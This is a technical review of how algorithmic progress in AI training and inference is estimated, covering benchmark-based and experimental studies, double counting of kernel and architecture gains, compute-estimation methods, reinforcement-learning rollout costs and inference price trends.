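Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took the observational approach. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute brings and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, since these share nearly the same methods and data. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 each year.

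This result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models:

| Source of k | k | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 2.7 |

With a smaller k, less of the improvement is attributed to compute and more to algorithms. Once the statistical uncertainty for each family is included, the yearly gain could be anywhere from 1 to 50. The estimate from all models is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the fit attributes part of the gain from better methods to compute. The equation also assumes that gains are equal at every scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues call this assumption the most important shortcoming and say they didn't have enough data to test it.

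They also estimated the rate more directly, by looking for later models that reached the same capability with less compute. This gave rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, but they consider this method less reliable.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefers the direct method. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each capability level, fits a line through those that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median gain across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. Overall, he expected a 20-fold gain the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

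A critic objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. The critic argued that Meta and xAI had used enormous amounts of compute to compensate for less efficient methods, so almost any later model of the same capability would look like a great advance. When Scher repeated the analysis without these two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic then withdrew the claim.

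Missing data is a related problem and harder to fix. Leading companies rarely publish their training compute, so the analysis leaves out models such as OpenAI's o1. If o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, the line for that level starts too high and falls too steeply. At one level Scher's method gives a 30,000-fold gain per year, which can't be a real rate of algorithmic progress. Outliers like this make the median more trustworthy than the average.

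Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, gave his best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. Counting all training compute, including post-training, he put progress at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. The number troubled him because it implies that DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different to him. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains each explain part of this discrepancy, but he isn't sure that they explain all of it.

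### How developers' choices can bias the estimates

Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) identified a problem that affects nearly all estimates from published models. Ho and colleagues' 2024 equation ignores differences between developers, who choose how much data and compute to use based partly on how good their methods are.

If the developers with the best methods need less data to compete and therefore use less, models trained on little data do surprisingly well. The fit then greatly underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes too little to time. In Whitfill's simulation, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% when the correlation between method quality and data use was −0.5, and as 16.5%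 when it was 0.5. These estimates depend on how much he assumed that developers differ.

One comparison suggests the 2024 estimate is too high. Ho and colleagues found a data exponent of about 0.04, while controlled experiments with fixed methods give about 0.37. With 0.37, the yearly growth rate of effective data would be about 0.1 instead of 0.9, which means effective data would grow 1.10-fold a year instead of 2.46-fold. Whitfill calls this ninefold overstatement of the growth rate a first-pass estimate, since the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the scale of the models in their data.

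Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k within model families, which avoids part of this problem because the methods hardly vary within a family, but their sample had only 12 models. Experiments such as those by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han avoid the problem entirely because the researchers choose the methods and the compute, but they have so far been run only at small scales.

### Disagreements about definition and about quantity

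| Estimate | Years | Yearly gain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | about 3 | Pre-training methods and data, by loss |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | Pre-training methods relative to an LSTM, as compute grows |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 1.57 | Public recipes and data at small budgets, by benchmarks |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | up to 2025 | 6 (1–50) | Mostly pre-training of leading models, without distilled models |
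| Scher | 2023–2025 | 16–60 | Catching up with earlier models, including post-training |
| Anson Ho's guess | 2026 | 10 (2–50) | All training, including post-training |

The estimates differ partly because their definitions differ. Scher measures how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability, which they can do partly by distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A catch-up rate therefore helps predict how fast capabilities spread, but it is little help in estimating how far a leading developer could get with the same compute and no stronger model to learn from.

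Whether better data counts toward the gain is also a matter of definition. Ho and colleagues include it, while Gundlach and colleagues leave it out of their 3,360-fold figure. The meaning of an estimate also depends on whether it includes post-training, whether it measures loss or benchmark performance, and whether it assumes a fixed or growing compute budget. For example, the same results from Gundlach and colleagues give a gain of 1.3-fold a year at a fixed 10¹⁶ FLOPs and 2.1-fold a year along growing budgets.

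Other disputes would remain even if everyone used the same definition. Researchers don't know whether the LSTM's slope holds beyond 10¹⁷ FLOPs, how much extra compute improves the capability of current models, or how strongly selection biases the observational estimates. They also disagree about how much better data has become. Gundlach and colleagues judge from published comparisons that most web collections are within a factor of 3 of one another, while Patel and Han measured a factor of 12.0 between the oldest and newest of theirs. The two figures come from different collections, budgets and benchmarks. Training on both of Patel and Han's collections at 10²¹ or 10²² FLOPs would test whether the newest one's advantage holds at that scale.

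## Where kernels and architectures appear in the count

A faster kernel and an architecture that needs less compute both let a developer train a better model on the same chips. Forecasters can record the improvement as more compute or as better algorithms, depending on how they measure compute. If they mix two ways of measuring, they can count the same improvement twice or miss it.

### FlashAttention's formal gain is 1

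*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of individual innovations. It takes training compute to be proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of training steps. FlashAttention changes neither, so its CEG is exactly 1.

Sanderson and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on web text for 50,000 steps each, with and without FlashAttention. It cut training time from 484 minutes to 320 for a model with about 110 million parameters, and from 106 to 83 for one with about 50 million. At a fixed price per GPU-hour, the larger model was about a third cheaper to train with FlashAttention.

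In these tests, the CEG is the number of steps the baseline took divided by the number the changed model needed to reach the baseline's final loss. If the changed model never reached that loss, its best loss became the target for both models.

| Change to the baseline | CEG, 50 million parameters | CEG, 110 million | Lowest loss, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.542 |
| FlashAttention | 1.063 | 1.000 | 3.532 |
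| Multi-query attention | 0.673 | 0.931 | 3.535 |
| Sparse attention | 0.515 | 0.964 | 3.418 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.836 | 1.421 | 3.498 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.870 | 1.350 | 3.398 |

FlashAttention gives the same output as standard attention, so its CEG of 1.063 must be noise, and other differences of that size mean little. Two of the other figures can't be right. At 110 million parameters, sparse attention and multi-query attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline, so they must have matched it within 50,000 steps, which would make their CEGs at least 1.

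Sanderson and colleagues classify both methods as innovations that help mainly with more compute, partly because their CEGs rose with model size. This evidence is weak because it covers only two small model sizes and the figures are inconsistent. Counting steps also leaves out the compute that sparse attention saves on each step.

### Sparse attention's gain of 4.8 to 7

Sanderson and colleagues also derived CEGs from published results. They calculated 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, but they did so by counting time, which they had excluded for FlashAttention.

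The 4.8 comes from a 2019 sparse transformer that matched a model with more than twice as many parameters. Each of its training steps took 0.55 units of time, compared with 1.33 for the larger model. Sanderson and colleagues multiply the two advantages to get 4.8 (2 × 1.33 ÷ 0.55). But the larger model's steps took longer partly because it had more parameters, so this counts the difference in size twice. If both models trained for the same number of steps, the gain would be about 2× measured by parameters, or 2.4× measured by training time.

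The 7 comes from Native Sparse Attention, which ran 9 times as fast as full attention in the forward pass and 6 times as fast in the backward pass. The geometric mean is 7.3, which Sanderson and colleagues round down. These are speedups of the attention operation. Sanderson and colleagues report the same kind of speedup for FlashAttention, 2 to 4 times, but leave it out of FlashAttention's CEG.

Under their own formula, Native Sparse Attention would have a CEG of about 1, because it leaves the parameters and the number of steps nearly unchanged. That answer is also unsatisfactory, because a formula based on parameters doesn't account for the arithmetic that sparse attention skips. If attention took half the running time, a sevenfold speedup of attention would make training only 1.75 times as fast.

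Sanderson and colleagues' range for mixture-of-experts models, 7 to 11, has a similar problem. The 11 is the ratio of GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B (30.84 million) to those for DeepSeek-V3 (2.788 million), so it includes differences in chips, utilisation and number formats, as well as DeepSeek's other innovations. They acknowledge such confounders and consider the 7, which comes from a comparison at equal FLOPs per token, more reliable.

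### Counting a faster kernel twice

FlashAttention gave a 1.5-fold speedup in the 110-million-parameter test, the same as a kernel would give by raising MFU from 30% to 45%. A developer can use such a speedup in two ways.

One way to use the speedup is to finish training sooner. The run executes the same FLOPs and produces the same model in a third less time, so effective compute doesn't change.

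The developer can instead keep the chips running for as long as before. They then execute 1.5 times as many FLOPs, which allows a larger model or more training data. Effective compute is 1.5 times as high because physical compute is. If a forecaster records the extra FLOPs as growth in compute and also credits the kernel with a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, the total becomes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is twice the actual growth on a logarithmic scale.

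A kernel that performs the same FLOPs faster isn't software progress as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it, because the run needs no less compute. It is easy to miscount the speedup as software progress because the kernel is itself software.

### Compute estimated from chip-hours

The definition works only if the forecaster knows how many FLOPs a run executed. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the group fills gaps in its database of AI models. Epoch prefers to count operations from the model's design and the amount of data. If it lacks those details, it multiplies chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation. For the image model ImageGPT, 2,500 days on one V100 at a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second and 30% utilisation give 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

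Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50%, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for language models. For Reflection AI's Beam, which was pretrained on 6,144 GPUs over 21.9 days, that assumption would give 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. This is 2.4 times the count from parameters and tokens, because Beam's model FLOP utilisation averaged only 18% and interruptions such as crashes took up some of the time. An analyst who used the higher figure would underestimate the efficiency of Beam's methods by a factor of 2.4.

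Assuming a utilisation figure can also cause a kernel's gain to be counted as algorithmic progress instead of compute. Suppose two runs use the same chips for the same time, the first at 30% MFU and the second, with a better kernel, at 45%. The second run performs 1.5 times as much computation, but a forecaster who assumes 30% for both will estimate that compute did not grow. Because the second model is better, a statistical fit would attribute the difference to better algorithms. The estimated total gain in effective compute, a factor of 1.5, is still correct.

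This could distort a trend if the estimation method changes over time. Epoch AI notes that counting operations often suits older research, where hardware details may be missing. For GPT-4, it had to rely on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. In a dataset that relies more on chip-hours in later years, the gains from kernels would gradually shift from compute to algorithms.

The distortion is probably small. Epoch AI found that utilisation grew about 1.1-fold a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2) in the 22 models for which it had estimates. It left this growth out of its breakdown of compute growth because the sample and the trend were small. Over five years, utilisation would grow by a factor of 1.6, while training compute, growing 4.2-fold a year, would increase about 1,300-fold. A single compute estimate that Epoch AI labels "confident" can be off by a factor of 3.

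Some compute figures can't be used to measure algorithmic progress. If a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI may infer its compute from benchmark scores by comparing it with models thought to be about equally efficient. The assumption about efficiency then determines the result, and Epoch AI advises excluding these figures from studies of compute and benchmarks.

Number formats cause a similar ambiguity. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. If a new chip runs 8-bit arithmetic at twice its 16-bit peak speed and a developer adapts training to use the 8-bit format, the FLOP count already includes the gain. Adding an algorithmic gain for "low-precision training" would count it twice.

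### A hybrid model under 6ND

Kernels change how fast chips execute FLOPs, while hybrids change how many FLOPs the model needs. Take a transformer with a width of 8,192 and replace three of every four attention layers, ignoring the cost of the new layers. With attention at n/(12d) of the other FLOPs, the saving is:

| Context | Attention, relative to other FLOPs | Total before | Total after | Saving |
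|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 0.083 | 1.083 | 1.021 | 1.06× |
| 131,072 tokens | 1.333 | 2.333 | 1.333 | 1.75× |

Developers usually do most of their training at shorter contexts. If 5% of the tokens are in sequences of 131,072 tokens and the rest are in sequences of 8,192, average compute per token falls from 1.146 to 1.036, a factor of 1.11. The factor of 1.75 would greatly overstate the saving for this training run, even though the finished model can read 131,072 tokens. It would be much more accurate for prefill at that length.

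In practice the saving would be slightly less than 1.11, since the new layers also need arithmetic and may run less efficiently.

When compute is estimated as 6ND, the choice of kernel or architecture doesn't change the count for a given N and D. Epoch AI's table of layer types includes a term for sequence length, but 6ND leaves it out. The omission made little difference for the original transformer. In Epoch AI's worked example, which uses sentences of 20 tokens, the term is about 0.5% of the total.

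The 6ND shortcut can also make a change of architecture look like a kernel improvement. Suppose the chips run at 45% of their peak for both models at 131,072 tokens, counting all arithmetic. MFU based on 6ND would be 45 ÷ 2.33 = 19% for the transformer and 45 ÷ 1.33 = 34% for the hybrid. An analyst might credit the engineers with a 1.75-fold improvement in utilisation, even though the chips are equally busy in both cases.

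Nevertheless, 6ND doesn't necessarily give the wrong total. Suppose a developer keeps the chips and training time the same and uses each saving to train on more tokens. The table shows apparent growth in compute, multiplied by the gain left over for algorithms:

| How the forecaster measures compute | Kernel raises MFU from 30% to 45% | Hybrid saves 1.11× |
|---|---|---|
| All FLOPs executed, including attention | 1.5 × 1 | 1 × 1.11 |
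| 6ND | 1.5 × 1 | 1.11 × 1 |
| Chip-hours at a fixed assumed MFU | 1 × 1.5 | 1 × 1.11 |
| 6ND, plus a separate gain for each innovation | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 | 1.11 × 1.11 ≈ 1.2 |

The first three methods give the same total and differ only in what it is attributed to. With 6ND, the hybrid's saving appears as growth in compute, because the developer can train on 1.11 times as many tokens. A forecaster double counts by adding a gain for an innovation whose effect is already in the compute figure.

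The agreement also depends on the mix of context lengths staying constant. If a developer moves 5% of training from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens without changing the architecture, the run needs about 6% more FLOPs. 6ND omits these extra FLOPs, and any resulting improvement in the model's performance looks like algorithmic progress.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses a broader measure that he calls a "compute multiplier". A multiplier of 2 means a developer can get the same score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. The multiplier can come from a better architecture or from running the model more efficiently on its hardware, and Amodei says new generations of hardware have the same effect. He guesses the improvement is now about fourfold a year.

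This is a measure of cost. In the example, the kernel has a multiplier of 1.5 and the hybrid has a multiplier of 1.11, regardless of how FLOPs are counted. Both figures are useful for working out what a given budget will buy.

If a multiplier already includes hardware gains, a forecaster who multiplies it by growth in FLOPs instead of growth in spending counts those gains twice. Suppose spending doubles in a year, chips deliver 1.3 times as many FLOPs per dollar, and the full multiplier, including that hardware gain, is 4. Effective spending grows 2 × 4 = 8-fold. Physical compute grows 2 × 1.3 = 2.6-fold, and multiplying that by 4 would give 10.4 instead of 8. After five years at these rates, the estimate would be too high by a factor of 3.7.

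It is unclear whether Amodei's estimate of 4-fold a year includes hardware gains. He compares it with 1.68-fold a year from a 2020 paper by his team, and says the older figure leaves out efficiency and hardware. That figure matches the 16-month halving time of Hernandez and Brown. If Amodei's own estimate includes chips that improve 1.3-fold a year, all other gains together come to about 3.1-fold a year.

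Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, finds the fourfold annual rate implausible. Over seven years it would compound to a roughly 16,000-fold improvement, and even on a cautious reading he takes Amodei to be claiming at least a 3,000-fold one. He suspects that much of this is double counting, though he says he has no experience training language models.

The total of 16,000 isn't a fair reading of Amodei, who gave 4 as the current yearly rate and thought progress had sped up. If the rate was 1.68 a year until 2020 and then rose steadily to 4 by 2025, the total over seven years would be about 330. Byrnes's better argument for a high total is that Amodei also writes that companies find a tenfold multiplier "every once in a while", and three of those would make 1,000. Amodei doesn't list the multipliers, so outsiders can't tell how many overlap or how many are already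 part of the growth in compute.

### Byrnes's categories and the ceiling on optimisation

Byrnes would put different kinds of progress into separate categories. Three of them matter for attention:

- Changes to the core learning algorithm, such as architectures and optimisers. He estimates that these have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, apart from the transformer itself.
- Methods that make long contexts practical, such as multi-query attention and multi-head latent attention. He considers them important but doesn't know how to quantify them.
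- Optimisations for particular hardware, such as FlashAttention, parallelisation and low precision. They can bring a large gain over a careless first version, perhaps 20-fold, but utilisation can't exceed 100%.

In his example of double counting, a company that trains at 60% utilisation buys more chips. The new connections between chips slow training down, so utilisation falls to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. If the company doubled its chips, its compute has doubled, and crediting the engineers with another factor of 1.5 would wrongly count it as a tripling.

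The evidence supports his ceiling. A reader's comment on his post lists utilisation in large training runs between 2019 and 2025, from 30% for Megatron-LM to 55% for MegaScale, with Llama 4 at 39%. The commenter gives no sources, but the figures fit Epoch AI's slow trend. Raising utilisation from 30–50% to 100% would bring a gain of only 2 to 3.3 times.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach looked at a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. He used AI tools to estimate the FLOPs behind each record. Between 2024 and 2026, nearly all the reduction in training time came from needing fewer FLOPs, and everything else sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1. But the contest's baseline already used FlashAttention and other optimised software, so it already included much of the possible gain from such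 software.

For the earlier period, Gundlach compares the cost of training the largest GPT-2 model in 2019 ($43,000 to $50,000) with the cost of replicating it in 2024 ($672). He divides the fall in cost by ten for better hardware and by three for fewer FLOPs, which leaves a factor of about 2.25 for better utilisation. He warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four.

The hardware figure seems too high. Gundlach takes the H100's peak as 1,979 TFLOP/s, twice its ordinary 16-bit peak of 989. If the replication used ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, hardware improved only about 5.5-fold per dollar, and correcting the figure roughly doubles the remaining factor.

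Byrnes made a similar calculation for nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 did. He suggests a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for optimisations and 8 for better data, which multiply to 600. He chose the factors to fit the total, so they are weak evidence for the size of any one saving. But the calculation has the right form, because it divides a single total and counts each saving only once.

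His categories are less helpful for classifying a particular innovation. A hybrid belongs in the first category because it changes the architecture, and in the second because its smaller cache makes long contexts practical. FlashAttention is an optimisation, but it also made longer training contexts possible. Sorting by what an innovation saves works better, because one innovation can then have several entries that don't overlap.

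### Kernels that make larger runs possible

Some researchers think speedups and multipliers don't measure the main value of this work. Gundlach calls non-FLOP improvements such as FlashAttention "enabling rather than directly cost-reducing", because they allow training runs that would otherwise be impractical. Patel and Han, whose experiments held context length fixed, take much the same view of model research in general. Gundlach and colleagues say that a single measure of FLOP efficiency captures only part of algorithmic progress, and list FlashAttention among the advances it leaves out.

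In Dao and colleagues' tests, standard attention ran out of memory at 65,536 tokens, but FlashAttention didn't. A speedup can't measure this difference, because standard attention has no running time at that length.

Effective compute doesn't need a separate factor for what a kernel makes possible, because that factor would count the same gain twice. If a kernel allows a larger training run, the extra FLOPs are already included in physical compute. If it allows a longer context, any benefit already appears in the model's performance.

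The enabling view concerns how much slower progress would have been without the kernels. In Byrnes's example, the company's engineers didn't raise utilisation from one year to the next, but without them, doubling the number of chips would have raised compute only 1.33-fold, because utilisation would have stayed at 40%. Their work contributed a factor of 1.5 that year, which is already included in the doubling of compute. A forecaster who expects progress to continue at the same rate should therefore assume that such work continues, but shouldn't add its effect to the growth in compute.

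### One entry per saving

To avoid both omissions and double counting, a forecaster can record each saving according to what it changes:

| What changes | Entry | How to measure it | Common double count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips execute more FLOPs, through more hardware, better kernels or lower precision | Physical compute | All FLOPs executed, including attention | Adding the kernel's speedup as an algorithmic gain |
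| The model needs fewer FLOPs per token | Architecture | Old cost ÷ new cost, averaged over the context lengths used in training | Adding it when 6ND already includes the extra tokens |
| The model learns more from the same number of tokens | Learning | CEG after removing the saving in FLOPs per token | Using a CEG that still includes that saving |
| A FLOP costs less | Cost | Dollars per FLOP | Multiplying a cost-based gain by growth in FLOPs |
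| Serving needs less memory or time | Inference | Cache size, or time per generated token | Adding it to training compute |

The first three entries multiply to give the growth in effective compute:

effective compute = FLOPs executed × architecture gain × learning gain

Low precision can appear in the count twice. Faster arithmetic raises the number of FLOPs executed, and any loss of accuracy makes the learning gain less than 1. Sparse attention reduces FLOPs per token, and if it also runs at lower utilisation, the hardware executes fewer FLOPs.

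Suppose a developer uses both the faster kernel and the hybrid, on the same chips and for the same time. Kimi Linear's overall gain is 1.16, and removing the saved arithmetic leaves a learning gain of 1.04, assuming that Moonshot's compute figures include attention. If that learning gain carries over to the larger model, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 × 1.11 × 1.04 ≈ 1.7. A forecaster who counted the kernel twice and used the full 1.16 would get 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.11 × 1.16 ≈ 2.9.

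When only parameters and tokens are known, the forecaster can use 6ND and set the architecture gain to 1, provided context lengths haven't changed much. When only chip-hours are known, the algorithmic gain includes changes in utilisation, and the forecaster should note this alongside the estimate.

Multi-query attention shows why inference should be counted separately from training. In the 2019 tests that Sanderson and colleagues cite, it reduced training time only from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds per token, but reduced decoding time from 46 to 3.8. An estimate of training compute leaves out this 12-fold speedup.

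## 2024 to 2026: inference, reinforcement learning and forecasts

A hybrid model or a smaller cache may save only a few percent of pre-training compute but still make generation several times as fast. Generation speed matters more now that reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer. Developers also train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own training text, so cheaper generation lowers the cost of training too. Forecasts of effective compute mostly start from estimates of pre-training progress, which don't include these savings.

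### Why long answers cost so much

A transformer reads its whole cache for each new token, so generating an answer of n tokens means reading about n²/2 cache entries in total. The entry for one token takes up 128 KiB in Llama 3.1 8B. For an answer of 1,024 tokens, an H100 reads 69 GB of cache, which takes about 0.02 seconds. For an answer 16 times as long (16,384 tokens), it reads 256 times as much (17.6 TB), which takes over 5 seconds.

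The chip also has to load the model's parameters at every step, but all the answers it is working on share that cost. Suppose an H100 generates 24 answers at once, memory traffic alone sets the speed, and the prompts are short:

| Length of each answer | Parameters read per step | Cache read per step, on average | Speedup from a cache a quarter the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 16 GB | 1.6 GB | 1.07× |
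| 16,384 tokens | 16 GB | 25.8 GB | 1.86× |

The smaller cache also frees memory. If the chip uses that memory to generate 96 long answers at once, it reads as much data per step as before but produces four times as many tokens. In pre-training at a context of 8,192 tokens, a hybrid model of width 8,192 saves only about 6% of the FLOPs.

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives the growing cache as the reason its models consist mostly of Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers. The largest model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 55 billion active parameters. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 64,000, NVIDIA reports that it has 5.9 times the throughput of GLM-5.1, 4.8 times that of Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times that of Qwen 3.5. These ratios don't isolate the effect of the architecture, because the models differ in size and NVIDIA ran its model on its own TensorRT-LLM software and the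 others on vLLM.

### How much of reinforcement learning is generation

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task in a batch several times. A program or another model scores these attempts, called rollouts, and the developer updates the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. The updated model then attempts the next batch. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, point out that generating rollouts is a bottleneck that pre-training doesn't have, because pre-training text already exists. Reinforcement learning needs new attempts after every update because the model has changed. When the model acts as an agent and uses tools, it must also wait for the tools to finish and process their output.

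*History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest measured shares, for models with 32 billion parameters trained on maths and code. Answers got longer during training, and in one run the average rose from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 within 320 steps. *SortedRL* (2026), *SRT* (2026) and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) report lower shares, the last two for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The last column shows how much faster the whole run would be if generation were three times as fast.

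| Source | Setting | Generation's share | Speedup of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Answers of 32K tokens or more | over 95% | over 2.7× |
| He and colleagues | Maths, up to 16K tokens | 91% | 2.5× |
| He and colleagues | Code, up to 16K tokens | 84% | 2.3× |
| *SortedRL* | Up to 16K tokens | 70% | 1.9× |
| *SRT* | Average of four algorithms | 65% | 1.8× |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Long reasoning | 58% | 1.6× |
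| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* | Various batch sizes | at least 50% | at least 1.5× |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Shorter, production-style answers | 49% | 1.5× |

Nearly all these figures come from researchers who were proposing a way to speed up generation, and who had reason to pick workloads where it takes a long time. But generation's share is largest for the longest answers, which fits the arithmetic of the cache. *M1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model based on Mamba, cites another measurement in which generation took more than three times as long as the parameter update.

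Generation's share of FLOPs can be much smaller than its share of chip time. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the developer uses every generated token for one update, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOPs. If it also takes 70% of the chip time, the chips perform about one-seventh as many FLOPs per second during generation as during updates. Part of the difference comes from memory traffic and part from idle chips.

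This makes chip-hours an unreliable measure of compute in reinforcement learning. If updates run at 35% of peak and generation at 5%, a run that spends 70% of its time on generation averages 14%. An analyst who assumed 35% throughout would overestimate the run's FLOPs by a factor of 2.5.

### From faster decode to cheaper training

In a 100-day run where generation takes 70 days, making generation three times as fast would cut it to 23.3 days and the whole run to 53.3 days. The run would be 1.9 times as fast. Even if generation took no time, the run would be only 3.3 times as fast, because the other 30 days would remain.

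Many developers overlap the two stages, with some chips generating new attempts while others train on the previous batch. NVIDIA did this for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, where generation was usually the slower stage. When the stages overlap, the gain depends on how the developer divides the chips between them. If the developer always divides the chips so that both stages finish at the same time, the gain is again 1.9, because the total work falls by the same amount.

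A smaller cache speeds up some parts of generation more than others. A few very long answers often delay a whole batch, and in one of He and colleagues' runs the first GPU to finish stood idle for about 76% of the generation stage. Near the end, a chip may be working on a single answer. With Llama 3.1 8B at 16,384 tokens, that chip reads 16 GB of parameters and only 2.1 GB of cache for each token, so cutting the cache to a quarter of its size speeds up generation by just 10%.

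Speculative decoding suits this situation better because the model checks several drafted tokens each time it loads its parameters. NVIDIA used it to make the generation stage 1.46 times as fast, saving the most time on the slowest answers. He et al. drafted tokens from the model's answers to the same prompts in earlier rounds, balanced the work across chips, and reported up to 2.6 times the performance of existing systems. Forecasters therefore can't attribute every speedup in reinforcement learning to changes in attention.

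The overall benefit to a developer also depends on how much of its training compute goes to reinforcement learning. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a hybrid reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning for three weeks on 512 H800s, or about 258,000 GPU-hours. Before that, MiniMax had continued pre-training the base model on 7.5 trillion more tokens. The model has 45.9 billion active parameters, so if the chips ran at 40% of peak, this earlier stage would take about 1.45 million GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning would then be 15% of the two stages combined, and making it 1.9 times as fast would make them only about 8% faster overall.

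### Hybrids and compressed caches during reinforcement learning

MiniMax calculates that, in theory, M1 needs less than half of DeepSeek-R1's FLOPs to generate 64,000 tokens and about a quarter to generate 100,000. It reports that M1's reinforcement learning run cost $534,700, and attributes the low cost to both the hybrid design and a new learning algorithm. How much the hybrid design contributed is unclear because there was no full-attention version of M1 to compare with. On a different model, the new algorithm alone matched an existing one in half as many steps.

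The hybrid caused a problem during reinforcement learning, which compares a token's probability when the model generated it with its probability during the update. MiniMax used different kernels for generation and updates, and small differences in precision between them stopped the model from improving until engineers fixed the mismatch. A few months later, the company returned to full attention, partly because its linear attention was sensitive to low precision.

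Compressing the cache only during generation creates a larger mismatch, because the model generates answers with a reduced cache but is updated using the full one. *Sparse-RL* (2026) reports that this made training collapse. After a correction, models of up to 7 billion parameters kept over 96% of the performance they reached with a full cache. An architecture that uses the same small cache in both stages avoids this problem, though not necessarily differences in numerical precision.

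Gholipour and colleagues propose measuring the resources needed to reach a given quality, which is close to the idea behind compute-equivalent gain. A method can reduce these resources by using less to generate each answer or by learning more from fewer answers. Only 12 of the 80 methods they compare have reported gains of both kinds. A threefold speedup in generation yields less than a threefold gain overall if the model then needs more answers to learn the same thing.

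### What inference prices show

Few developers publish how much compute they use to serve a model, but prices are public. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) used these prices to estimate how fast inference is becoming more efficient. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. This accounts for reasoning models that have a low price per token but use many tokens. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition maths (AIME) and software engineering (SWE-bench Verified).

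They then fitted

log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

where logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) and c gives the change in price over time at a constant score. The main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. The price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

Part of that decline came from competition and better chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can host, so no provider should be able to charge much more than its costs. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices. Suppose prices fall 6-fold a year for closed models and 4-fold for open ones, while chips deliver 1.3 times as much computation per dollar. Shrinking profit margins account for a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, hardware for 1.3, and everything else for 4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1.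 With the real data, the remaining factor is about 3 a year.

Unlike estimates based on pre-training loss, this estimate includes gains from attention kernels, smaller caches and better serving software. The paper defines algorithmic progress as a reduction in the operations needed for a task, but prices also fall when the same operations run at higher utilisation or when hosts of open models accept lower profits. The factor of 3 is therefore a remainder that combines several effects, and the paper doesn't measure how much each contributes.

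Distillation may account for much of the fall in prices. When a small distilled model matches a score that previously required a much more expensive model, the price of that score falls sharply, although nobody has found a cheaper way to reach it without the large model. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that greater use of distillation or mixture of experts in the more capable models may explain the difference. If distillation alone halved prices every year, all other improvements would contribute only a factor of 1.5.

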